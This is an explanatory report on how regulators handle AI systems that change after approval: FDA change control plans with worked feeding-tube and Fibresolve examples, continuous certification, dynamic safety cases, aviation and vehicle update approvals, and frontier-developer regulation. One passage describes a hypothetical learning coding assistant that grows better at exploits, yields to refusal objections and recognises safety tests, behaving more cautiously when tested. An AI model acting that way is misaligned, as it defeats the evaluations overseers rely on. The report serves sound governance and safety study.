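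Another rule limits the use of unreviewed changes as a basis for clearing new devices. Most devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare its product with the version from before any planned changes. It can use an updated version for comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

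### Automatic and local updates

The guidance covers both adaptive and locked models. A manufacturer must state whether a person or the software will carry out each update and how often updates will happen, from once a year to continuously. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but regards them as more complex. It suggests limits on how much they can change the model and urges manufacturers to discuss them with the agency before submitting an application.

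An automatic update needs a steady supply of correct answers to learn from and to test against. A feeding-tube detector could take these from radiologists' reports. For a model that predicts whether a tumour will return, the answers may take years to arrive, and treatment may have changed by then.

Updates can also be global, with every customer receiving the same model, or local, with a version adapted to one hospital or patient. For local updates, the manufacturer describes what conditions justify an adaptation and makes sure the labelling matches the version at each site. Local models may suit their patients better, but the manufacturer has to test each one separately, because each has its own errors and there are fewer cases in which to find them.

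### What users learn, and what happens when a change fails

The FDA recommends that manufacturers use labelling to tell users that a device uses machine learning, has an authorised change control plan and may perform differently after an update. After each change, manufacturers should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. Public summaries should outline the planned changes, the tests and the criteria for passing them, but can leave out trade secrets. Labels should not describe changes that are not yet in the available version. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider whether users can decline an update, but does not require manufacturers to offer this choice.

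If a new version misses a pass mark and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer records the result and does not release the change. It may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a batch of corrupted image files. This exception is sensible, but it gives a manufacturer that wants to release an update a reason to find such a cause.

A significant change that is outside the plan or departs from the protocol will probably need a new application. Releasing it without one would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction.

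### A worked example: finding misplaced feeding tubes

In the FDA's feeding-tube example, software examines chest X-rays and moves those with a possibly misplaced tube to the front of the radiologist's queue. The FDA uses letters in place of performance figures, so the numbers here are hypothetical. The software catches 88 percent of misplaced tubes (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90 percent of well-placed ones unflagged (its specificity). The manufacturer plans to retrain it on new X-rays from the same kinds of patients and machines to catch more misplaced tubes.

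For the test, the manufacturer collects 2,000 X-rays from six hospitals that supply no training data. Three radiologists label each image. A separate team holds the images and tells the developers only the totals. Each attempt at an update uses a fresh batch, because developers who repeatedly see results on the same images start to fit the model to them, even without training on them.

The two versions read the same images, so what matters is the cases on which they disagree. If the new version gains b correct answers, loses c and reads n images, the difference and its 95 percent interval are

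d = (b − c) / n, and d ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Among the 600 misplaced tubes, the new version catches 36 that the old one missed and misses 12 that the old one caught. The new version passes only if the whole interval lies above the limit in the plan.

| Measure | Limit in the plan | Old version | New version | Difference in points (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
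| Sensitivity, all 600 misplaced tubes | Must rise | 528 (88.0%) | 552 (92.0%) | +4.0 (+1.8 to +6.2) | Pass |
| Specificity, all 1,400 well-placed tubes | Loss under 2 points | 1,260 (90.0%) | 1,253 (89.5%) | −0.5 (−1.6 to +0.6) | Pass |
| Sensitivity, 200 images from bedside machines | Loss under 5 points | 170 (85.0%) | 180 (90.0%) | +5.0 (+0.5 to +9.5) | Pass |
| Sensitivity, 60 patients with earlier chest surgery | Loss under 5 points | 51 (85.0%) | 48 (80.0%) | −5.0 (−13.5 to +3.5) | Fail |

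The update is better overall but fails because of the group in the last row. The new version gained two correct answers in that group and lost five. This could be bad luck, but the group is too small to tell. Even if the gains and losses had been equal and the two versions had disagreed just as often, the interval would still have reached 8.6 points below zero and the update would have failed. An update only as good as the old version would need to be tested on about 370 such patients to have an 80% chance of passing.

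In any change control plan, a strict limit on performance loss in a small patient group can block every update, while a limit loose enough to be met with 60 patients could allow a real loss of several points. The FDA asks manufacturers which high-risk groups they will test and how they will choose the sample size, but its guidance sets no general margins.

The manufacturer records the failure and keeps the old version in use. The plan allows another attempt, so the manufacturer adds more post-surgery X-rays to the training data, retrains the model, and collects a new test batch with 400 misplaced tubes from this group. The old version catches 340 of them and the new one catches 344, including 24 that the old version missed, but it misses 20 that the old version caught. The interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to +4.2 points, so the update passes this time, provided it meets the other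 limits again.

For the first four weeks, the new version runs alongside the old one at five hospitals with its results hidden. The manufacturer then releases it everywhere, with notes that give its sensitivity and specificity. Radiologists eventually read every X-ray, so they find the misplaced tubes that the software missed. The new version should miss about 40 in every 500 misplaced tubes, compared with 60 for the old one. Under the plan, the manufacturer returns to the old version if the new one misses more than 55 in a batch of 500. If the new version performs as expected, chance alone would cause this in fewer than one batch in 100. The FDA asks whether a manufacturer has rollback criteria "if applicable", which is weaker than requiring them.

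### A real update

Fibresolve, made by the US company IMVARIA, reads chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software was updated under a plan that the FDA authorised with the original device. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can forcibly breathe out. When those details are missing, the software falls back on version 1.

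The company tested both versions on 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. With version 2, sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 percent and specificity from 86.6 to 88.0 percent. The versions disagreed on about ten patients, and the published rates imply that version 2 was right on roughly eight and version 1 on two. This is decent evidence that the update did not make performance much worse, but it only weakly supports an improvement.

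The plan's non-inferiority margin, the largest allowed loss relative to version 1, was 10 percentage points, or about a quarter of version 1's sensitivity. The company based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. This is an odd way to choose it, because a smaller original study would have produced a wider interval and so a larger margin, even though a missed diagnosis would harm patients just as much.

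Fixed minimums gave more protection than the 10-point margin. Like version 1, version 2 also had to show sensitivity above 30 percent and specificity above 80 percent. With only 83 IPF patients, an update that found two fewer of them than version 1 would probably have failed the sensitivity test, even though that drop is well within the 10-point margin.

Results from the same 300 patients had supported version 1's authorisation. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues kept these patients out of training, and reusing them allowed a direct comparison of the two versions. But their records date from 2005 to 2018, so the test could not show how version 2 performs with newer scanners or current patients. For this reason, the FDA asks manufacturers in its guidance how they will add to or replace old data. The subgroup results were only exploratory, although the company's protocol called for a check that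 no subgroup had become worse. Among patients with well-preserved lung function, both versions detected only 11.8 percent of IPF cases.

### How many devices have a plan

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024, 28 (about one in six) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. US companies made 17 of them. These figures include plans that manufacturers may never use.

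Evidence from 2026 comes from individual clearances. GE HealthCare (2026) announced on 4 June that the FDA had cleared MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0 with a predetermined change control plan. The software outlines organs on scans so that clinicians can plan radiotherapy. The clearance covered new models, including one for brain scans, and the company expects the plan to help it extend the software to more parts of the body and types of imaging. That sounds broader than routine retraining, but the announcement does not give the regions and pass marks in the plan, which determine whether it is.

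The company's AIR Recon DL, by contrast, received its August clearance without a plan. The FDA now records in its public database whether each cleared device has one, which should make later counts easier.

Few, if any, medical devices on the market appear to learn continuously. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing adaptive medical AI. Manufacturers generally lock the models after authorisation. Fibresolve's developers, for example, built and tested one new version and then locked it. So far, the FDA's permission for ordinary releases has mattered more than its openness to automatic updates.

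### Other regulators

In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices agency, the MHRA, published joint principles for these plans. The agencies agreed that a plan should be focused and bounded, proportionate to risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and part of oversight throughout the product's life. The principles do not set pass marks or give legal permission for changes. Health Canada has since included these plans in its guidance for machine-learning devices, with much the same three parts as the FDA's. Britain had no legal route equivalent to section 515C when the MHRA signed the principles.

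The International Medical Device Regulators Forum proposed a common description of these plans in September 2025 (IMDRF, 2025). It too divides a plan into the changes, the protocol with its acceptance criteria, and an assessment of the changes' impact, and it applies the idea to medical software generally. The EU's AI Act has an exception for changes a provider has determined in advance, though *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed the description of those changes must be.

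### When another company controls the model

A change control plan assumes the manufacturer decides when its model changes. This will not hold for many generative AI devices, because they run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trains and updates. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists further difficulties: such devices can accept open-ended inputs, perform several tasks and give different answers to similar prompts.

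The existing guidance applies to generative AI, but FDA staff acknowledged in the agency's webinar that the guidance has no recommendations specific to generative AI. They advised manufacturers to consult the FDA first.

A hypothetical device drafts radiology reports using a language model on a vendor's servers. In the description of modifications, the device maker could write little more than that the vendor will release new versions. The maker cannot describe how the vendor will retrain the model. The maker also cannot be sure that its test cases stay out of the training data, especially if it has already sent them to the vendor's servers.

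The maker can still test each new version, but a draft has no single correct wording, so a qualified person has to read each one. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one draft in 1,000 omits a serious finding, the maker needs about 3,000 drafts with no such omission. At five minutes each, reading them takes a radiologist 250 hours for every vendor update. If the new version fails, the maker can go back to the old one only while the vendor still offers it.

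An unannounced update is worse because the device changes before its maker has tested anything. On a strict reading of the FDA's guidance, another company's decision could then leave the maker selling a significantly modified device without authorisation. A PCCP would not necessarily help. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that such a plan is not blanket permission for "unrestricted model replacement".

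### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA opened a consultation on medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026), is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy changes. It also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the FDA paper, on subjects including risk, evaluation before sale, monitoring afterwards and AI agents.

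The FDA wants to know how device makers could detect and respond to changes in another company's foundation model, but it does not propose to do this work itself. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that the device maker must evaluate the finished device, not just the foundation model. The finished device is the right thing to test because the same model can behave differently with different instructions, patient records and safety filters. But a single update from a vendor could then require hundreds of device makers to repeat their tests.

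The agency also raises the possibility of master files for foundation models. A master file is a confidential submission in which a supplier describes its component to the FDA, so that device makers can refer to it without seeing trade secrets. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. A vendor could use the file to show FDA reviewers how it trained its model. The file would help with updates only if the vendor kept it current and warned device makers of changes, because they have to act on them.

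According to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before sale in return for relying more on monitoring afterwards. A PCCP makes a different exchange, in which a manufacturer can release a change without a new application but must first pass a defined test.

The agency received more than 500 comments, and *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), describes the advice in them as competing and widely varied. The proposal on monitoring is open to dispute. One argument for it is that no test before sale can cover every question a patient or doctor might ask a chatbot, and real use produces cases that no tester would think of. Demanding near-certainty before sale would therefore keep useful devices off the market while adding little knowledge.

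The argument against it is that patients are harmed while the evidence accumulates, and somebody has to notice that harm. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual decline in performance, because it is not a reportable event. A vendor's update could cause a sudden decline at every hospital on the same day, which should be easier to spot but would affect many more patients before anyone responded.

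How much uncertainty is tolerable probably depends on who checks the output. A radiologist who reads the scan as well as the draft can catch an omission and report it, but a patient who is wrongly reassured at home may never find out. The FDA's proposed risk framework partly accounts for this. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes one of the framework's two scales as running from information that directs no action to fully autonomous action. It would be reasonable to accept more uncertainty at the lower end of that scale if the person receiving the information can judge it.

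The paper does not commit the FDA to anything, though a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it is meant to inform future guidance. In the meantime, device makers can avoid much of the problem by using a snapshot, a version of the foundation model whose weights stay fixed, either on their own servers or under a contract that forbids unannounced changes. They can then choose whether to adopt a vendor's new release, test it, and switch back if necessary. An update handled this way could more plausibly fit within a PCCP. However, the device maker does not get the vendor's corrections promptly, and a snapshot on the vendor's servers is available only until the contract lets the vendor retire it.

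## Continuous certification: treating evidence as something that expires

A predetermined change control plan covers changes that a manufacturer makes to its device. But a device can also perform worse even if the manufacturer changes nothing, because patients, scanners and treatments change. Under continuous certification, the developer keeps testing the device after release, and the approval lapses if the results fall short or the tests stop.

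### Locking a model or letting it change

*Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019), published eight months after the FDA's first discussion paper on change control plans, describes the regulator's dilemma. Once a regulator has judged a medical model safe and effective, it can authorise only the version it reviewed, or it can let the model go on learning. The evidence still applies to a locked model, but its mistakes remain, whereas an adaptive model may correct its mistakes but becomes a model the regulator has never examined.

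Babic and colleagues argue that the distinction between locked and adaptive models misses the main risks, which both share. One is covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs, such as when a hospital starts treating older patients. Another is concept drift, a change in what the inputs mean. For example, a blood result that used to signal danger might become harmless because of a new treatment. Models can also be unstable, giving very different answers for nearly identical patients. Babic and colleagues therefore favour continuous, cooperative monitoring of how a system works in each setting.

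Suppose a locked model flags 90 percent of patients who have a disease and 10 percent of those who don't. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, half of the model's alerts are correct. If the disease rate falls to one in fifty, fewer than one alert in six is correct. The model's weights haven't changed, and it would still pass its original test. The case for expiring approvals therefore applies to nearly all the AI already in use, including systems that never learn after release.

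Locking a model still has value because it makes deterioration easier to diagnose. If a locked model gets worse, engineers know the cause lies in its surroundings, and they can test the same weights again. With an adaptive model, they have to work out whether the model changed, its surroundings changed, or both.

### Models that learn from their users

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) extends the argument to large language models. Developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it, so evaluators test the same weights that users will get. In continual learning, the weights keep changing in response to use, so the evaluation goes out of date without a new release to show when. Errors are also harder to remove than in a chatbot that looks things up in stored documents, because an operator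 can delete a bad document but nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad lesson from the weights.

The essay's example is a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users' reactions. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, so it becomes better at exploiting them than the capability tests showed. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so it learns to give way more easily, even though no one is attacking it. It may also learn to recognise safety tests by their style and behave more cautiously in them than elsewhere.

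These are thought experiments, and in January 2026 the essay's author thought continual learning at scale was still fairly far off for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. But the mechanism is plausible, because later learning alters the same weights that store safety training. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk for machine-learning researchers, Stephanie Chan treats fine-tuning as a weak form of continual learning and points to evidence that even fine-tuning on harmless data can degrade a model's safety training.

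Chan argues that much of today's safety work fails once models keep changing after release. Developers evaluate a model before release, and the tests cost too much to repeat continually. The reinforcement learning that gives a model its desired behaviour is also a massive, expensive stage of training that developers cannot redo after every update. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 sets of weights a day. If a safety evaluation took one hour, 30,000 evaluations would have to be running at any time.

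Frequent testing can also make the tests less reliable. A model that learns from everything it handles will learn from the tests too, and may get better at passing them without getting safer. Engineers can largely avoid this by copying the weights, testing the copy offline and deleting it. As with the feeding-tube detector, each round also needs fresh test cases, because the developer still sees the results.

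This remedy works because even a model without discrete versions has definite weights at any moment. It only lacks a point at which somebody decides to release them. A developer could restore that point by letting a private copy learn, testing it and releasing it once a week. The deployed model would be a few days out of date, which seems a minor drawback in most safety-critical uses. The approach is much less practical in another of Chan's scenarios, where half the world's adults have a personal assistant that learns about their lives, because each assistant might need its own tests.

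### Proposals for keeping approvals current

The Oxford essay suggests several responses and concedes that none is fully developed. Under a drift bound, a deployed model must stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state, and exceeding that distance triggers a new evaluation. Engineers could check the distance after the model has learned, or they could have a guarantee beforehand of how far its behaviour could move. A guarantee would be far more useful, because an authority could approve all learning within it in advance.

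It is also probably out of reach for now. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) considered bounding how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour. They knew of no technique for doing so and doubted that anyone would develop one soon. In deep learning generally, nobody can guarantee how a model will change before seeing the new data. Ugare and colleagues' bound for last-layer updates is a very narrow exception.

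That leaves tripwires, and regulators have not agreed where to set them or which measure of distance to use.

Update logs would record what a model learned in use, so that investigators could trace a change in behaviour to its cause. They would help explain harm after the event, but they wouldn't prevent it.

Developers could also put safety behaviour in a stable part of the model and confine learning to a separate part, but the learning part, like an adapter, could still affect every answer. Chan asks whether networks could have a protected core of this kind, but cites research suggesting that a skill is hard to isolate from the broader abilities that support it.

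Another proposal is to monitor the model's internal features. If researchers could identify, say, 50 features that produce refusals, engineers could check that all 50 still worked after each batch of updates. This might take less work than testing thousands of prompts, and it could reveal decay before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods describe a fixed model, and no mature tools exist for tracking a feature as the model learns. Even with its refusal features intact, a model could also fail to refuse harmful requests if it no longer recognised them as harmful.

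Chan has some hope for classifiers that screen a model's activity during use, and for metamorphic tests, which check how a model's answers relate to each other when the right answer may change. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic law the same way by day and by night, even if the law changes. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they are probably not enough.

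### Dynamic safety cases

A regulator needs a rule for turning whichever measurements it chooses into a decision. A dynamic safety case provides one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, and the dynamic kind links the argument's claims to live measurements. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Denney and colleagues.

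Engineers first divide the claim that the system is safe into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. They then give a claim a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, crossing the threshold means the system has violated the claim.

Herd and Heinemann's example is a detector of traffic cones for a car driving through roadworks. Before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With r successes and s failures, they calculate

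belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

which gives about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.001. They then raise the uncertainty, because the test images may not represent real roads well.

In operation, a monitor examines ten video frames at a time. A frame fails if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. If three of the ten frames failed and engineers simply added these results to the earlier counts, the success rate would fall only from 95.66 to 95.55 percent, and a serious problem would look like noise. Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty that moves belief directly into disbelief when frames fail, so confidence drops at once after a violation and rises slowly during trouble-free driving.

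The result is a warning level, not the probability of an accident. The test took place in a simulator, where every cone's position is known. On a real road, the monitor would need another way to find out what the detector had missed. The method also treats successive groups of frames as independent, although they often show nearly the same scene.

Engineers can set the system to act only if a drop in confidence persists. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), persistent alerts reopen the affected claims, and engineers decide whether to renew the evidence by proof, simulation or manual review. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds claims that compare each version with the previous one, using time-stamped evidence.

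### A worked example: from one claim to a lost certificate

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes explicit rules for expiry, though nobody has yet tested whether they improve decisions. Each piece of evidence carries a record of the exact configuration tested, a review date and a list of the components it depends on. If evidence depends critically on a component, a patch to that component requires a review, a minor change requires a retest, and a major change invalidates the evidence. An authorisation cannot outlast the hard expiry date of any evidence behind it, and an expired authorisation counts as no authorisation.

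A hypothetical coding assistant learns from its users, and its developer claims that it complies with fewer than 1 percent of requests for malware. Each week, engineers copy the weights and test the copy on 2,000 new malware requests. Under Srivastava's rule for rates, the results support the claim only if the upper confidence limit on the compliance rate is no higher than 1 percent, which here means the copy can comply with at most 12 of the requests.

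| When | Failures | Status of the claim | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | 4 of 2,000 | Supported | The certifier issues a certificate for 26 weeks |
| Week 6 | 7 of 2,000 | Supported | No action |
| Week 11 | 12 of 2,000 | Supported, just | No action |
| Week 12 | 27 of 2,000 | Unresolved | The developer suspends the learning model and orders a larger test |
| Week 12, retest | 70 of 5,000 | Refuted | The certifier withdraws the certificate |

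The certificate ends 14 weeks early. Under Srivastava's rules, the developer could keep the learning model in service at week 12 only behind a control outside the model, with evidence that this control stops the malware from reaching anyone. An untested output filter would not qualify. The developer can instead seek approval to run the snapshot saved at sign-off as a locked model, since the evidence on those weights has not expired.

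By week 11, the failure rate had tripled, but the claim still held. A drift bound that compared the model with its state at sign-off could have triggered a review sooner, but it would also have raised more false alarms. The delay matters because withdrawing the certificate does not recall malware the model has already produced. If users make 10,000 malware requests a week, the model complies with about 20 of them at sign-off and about 135 in week 12.

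### Trials in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 the European standards body ETSI published *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems*, a specification for this kind of certification. Under the specification, software collects measurements, compares them with thresholds and updates the AI system's status. A certification body could connect its own software to this evidence to renew or revoke a "living certificate" automatically. Srivastava's register, by contrast, only reports that a decision is due and leaves it to a person. Automatic revocation is faster, but suddenly withdrawing a model that a hospital relies on could also harm patients.

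One of ETSI's examples is a model that forecasts sales for an online retailer. An index of how far current data differ from the training data reaches 0.27, above the limit of 0.20. After three days over the limit, the status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)" and the developer has eight days to retrain the model. The example does not specify whether the retailer should keep using the forecasts in the meantime. In ETSI's other example, a customer-support assistant exposes personal data in 0.3 percent of the outputs and log entries checked, and passes because the limit is 0.5 percent. At that rate, an assistant producing 100,000 outputs a month could leak personal data about 300 times a month and remain certified.

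Practical experience is limited. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried the method on a system that answers questions about medical images, in a proof of concept that applied only part of the relevant guidelines. *EMERALD* (2025) describes a European project to offer continuous certification as a service for cloud computing, and lists obstacles such as incompatible monitoring tools, many different security schemes and a fragmented market. These obstacles are discouraging for AI, because it is far easier for software to check whether a server encrypts its disks than whether a model will refuse a dangerous request. No trial appears to have led a regulator to withdraw a live certificate from a learning model.

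### Cost, access and harm before the alarm

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes certificates for frontier developers that are downgraded automatically after a material change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor model behaviour continuously. The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that continuous access would cost several million dollars a year per engagement. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but many medical device makers could not.

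At the proposal's higher levels of assurance, even well-funded auditors would need access to model weights, training runs and internal safety discussions, and few experts have both the necessary skills and financial independence from the companies. A regulator that receives only a stream of measurements depends on the developer to choose them well and report them honestly. There is also no consensus on how large a change should trigger recertification.

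EU law offers limited help so far. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), both routes to conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets EU requirements before sale, assume a test at one point in time. The paper recommends research into monitoring that would feed periodic reassessments instead of requiring full recertification. This looks more workable than a certificate that changes by the minute, because regulators get a dated snapshot to examine and bad results can still trigger an earlier review.

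Neither arrangement prevents harm before an alarm. Developers can reduce that harm by testing each update before release and giving it to a small share of users first. This is reasonable for failures that are frequent enough to measure and mild enough to tolerate for a week. It is a poor defence against a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, because a single failure could be catastrophic. For such risks, developers have to make the case for safety before release, and monitoring can only supplement it.

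## Certifying the developer's process instead of each version

Testing every version, before or after release, gets harder as their number grows. The FDA took about nine months to clear GE's scanner software, and a language model developer may release several updates in that time. The staff, test suites and release rules behind those updates change more slowly. A regulator could therefore examine the organisation, certify that it handles changes well, and let it release updates without seeking approval for each one.

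One examination of the developer's process would cover many releases, including unforeseen ones that a predetermined change control plan cannot cover. A developer could also fix a dangerous flaw on the day it found it. In exchange, the regulator would accept indirect evidence, since a good testing record makes the next version more likely to be safe but is not a test of that version.

### Aircraft makers that approve their own changes

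Aviation authorities have delegated some approvals for decades. In Europe, a company that holds a design organisation approval from EASA can classify its own design changes as minor or major and approve the minor ones. Since 2019, EASA has also been able to let some holders approve certain major changes. The company must have an independent check on its engineers' demonstrations of compliance. The design organisation approval does not expire, but EASA can restrict or revoke it.

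In the United States, the FAA authorises a unit inside an aircraft manufacturer to decide on the agency's behalf whether a design meets the rules, under its Organization Designation Authorization programme. The manufacturer still pays the unit's members. They know the design better than a visiting official could, which is the main practical argument for the arrangement.

Employees who do certification work for the FAA inside a manufacturer are in an awkward position. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived undue pressure. Under the 2020 certification Act, the FAA individually approves the employees who do this work at airliner manufacturers, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty.

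### Certified update systems for cars

Car makers often send software wirelessly to vehicles already on the road. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts international vehicle rules, covers this in UN Regulation 156. The Spanish text, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), sets out two layers of approval. A manufacturer first obtains a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures by which it prepares, checks and delivers updates. It then applies for approval of each vehicle type, and the authority tests a vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has put its documented measures into practice.

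The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements. In the Netherlands, the vehicle authority RDW or a technical service it designates carries out the audit, according to RDW's *Software updates*.

Regulation 156 certifies the manufacturer's procedure for deciding which changes need review. For every update, the manufacturer has to work out which other systems depend on the updated one, which vehicles can take the update, and whether it affects anything an authority has approved. The manufacturer also considers whether the update adds or enables a function, and whether the old test results still apply to the vehicle. A change that affects an approval can still require an extension or a new approval.

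An identifier called the RXSWIN links the installed software to its approval. The X stands for the number of a regulation, so software relevant to approval under Regulation 152 (automatic emergency braking) has an R152SWIN. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer keeps a register of all the software versions each identifier covers, with checksums or similar values that reveal unauthorised changes.

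Suppose a manufacturer retrains the camera network that controls its emergency brake. If the change leads to an extended approval, the manufacturer updates the software identifier, R152SWIN. If the manufacturer concludes that the existing approval still covers the brake, the identifier can stay the same, even though every weight may have changed. The register distinguishes the two networks, but an authority may not have examined the second one. The manufacturer's conclusion depends on whether the old test results still apply, which is especially hard to judge after retraining.

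Governments are still adjusting the system, and in November 2025 they adopted a revision by 42 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. In March 2026 Germany reported problems with assessment and enforcement in a case where one authority had certified the management system and another had approved the vehicle. Germany proposed that the same authority do both, according to GlobalAutoRegs' log of official documents. Britain replied that a management system covers a manufacturer's whole organisation, so the rule would have huge consequences for companies that use several authorities. It suggested better exchange of information instead. Germany's concern seems more important for AI, because an authority that relies on someone else's audit may have no easy way to tell whether it was thorough.

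### The FDA's Precertification pilot

In July 2017, the FDA launched its Software Precertification pilot to explore relying more on company-level assessment. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes a model in which the agency would appraise the organisation, decide whether a product needed review before sale, shorten any such review, and use data from actual use to verify that the product remained safe and effective.

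Nine organisations took part in the pilot: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA stopped at nine because a US paperwork law requires agencies to get clearance from the White House budget office before putting identical questions to ten or more respondents. Organisations are also less permanent than the case for certifying them requires, as two of the nine show. Google bought Fitbit in 2021, during the pilot, and Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023.

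FDA staff first took old applications and replaced some of the usual software documents with an appraisal of the company. They concluded that reviewers should receive either a simple statement that the company was precertified or a detailed report of the appraisal, because high-level summaries raised more questions than they answered. The FDA then planned to compare mock applications with real ones for new devices submitted through De Novo, its route for novel products. Devices still had to pass ordinary review to reach the market.

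*The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022) concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under existing law. Few devices qualified for the De Novo route. Any special requirements the FDA set for a participant's device would also have applied to later equivalent devices from companies outside the pilot. The agency also could not require participants to supply more information than the law already required. It said a new system would need legislation. Three months later, Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise predetermined change control plans, which still apply to a particular device.

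The FDA also found that appraising a company could not replace device-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, a problem new legislation would not have solved. It could not yet identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. A company with excellent version control and complaint handling can still build a model that performs badly on a particular disease.

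The early appraisals also lacked fixed criteria, so their results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. The FDA later identified 250 indicators and metrics on subjects such as defects, rollbacks and regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken what used to work. In *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2022) complained that the FDA's report contained no key findings. That is a little unfair, given what the FDA found about clinical review. But the agency assumed that rigorous processes produce safe software, and the pilot was too small to test this.

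### Regulating frontier developers as companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a related argument about the most capable AI. They want the law to apply to large developers based on what those companies spend or do, and to give less weight to the properties of individual models or how people use them. Ball is a policy researcher who has since worked at the White House and joined OpenAI, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

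They argue against using models as the trigger, starting with the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Soon after the governor vetoed it in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which performs better when it has more time to reason. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A trigger based on dangerous behaviour would give developers a reason not to look for such behaviour.

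Some risks also arise outside any single model. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might also have a capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model with a lot of it, and the two could be more dangerous together than either is alone.

Ball and Ramakrishnan then ask, "what counts as a new model?" Requiring full disclosure after every small change to the weights or surrounding software would be unworkable, but a looser definition could miss important changes. They suggest that a developer report at regular intervals any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in the systems it is training, storing or running, and how it looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of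 severe harm, whether or not it called the result a new model.

This would end much of the argument over names, but someone would still have to judge whether an update is likely to bring a substantial gain. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that new capabilities would remain difficult to detect and measure. A series of small updates, none of them a major decision, might become known only through the next regular report.

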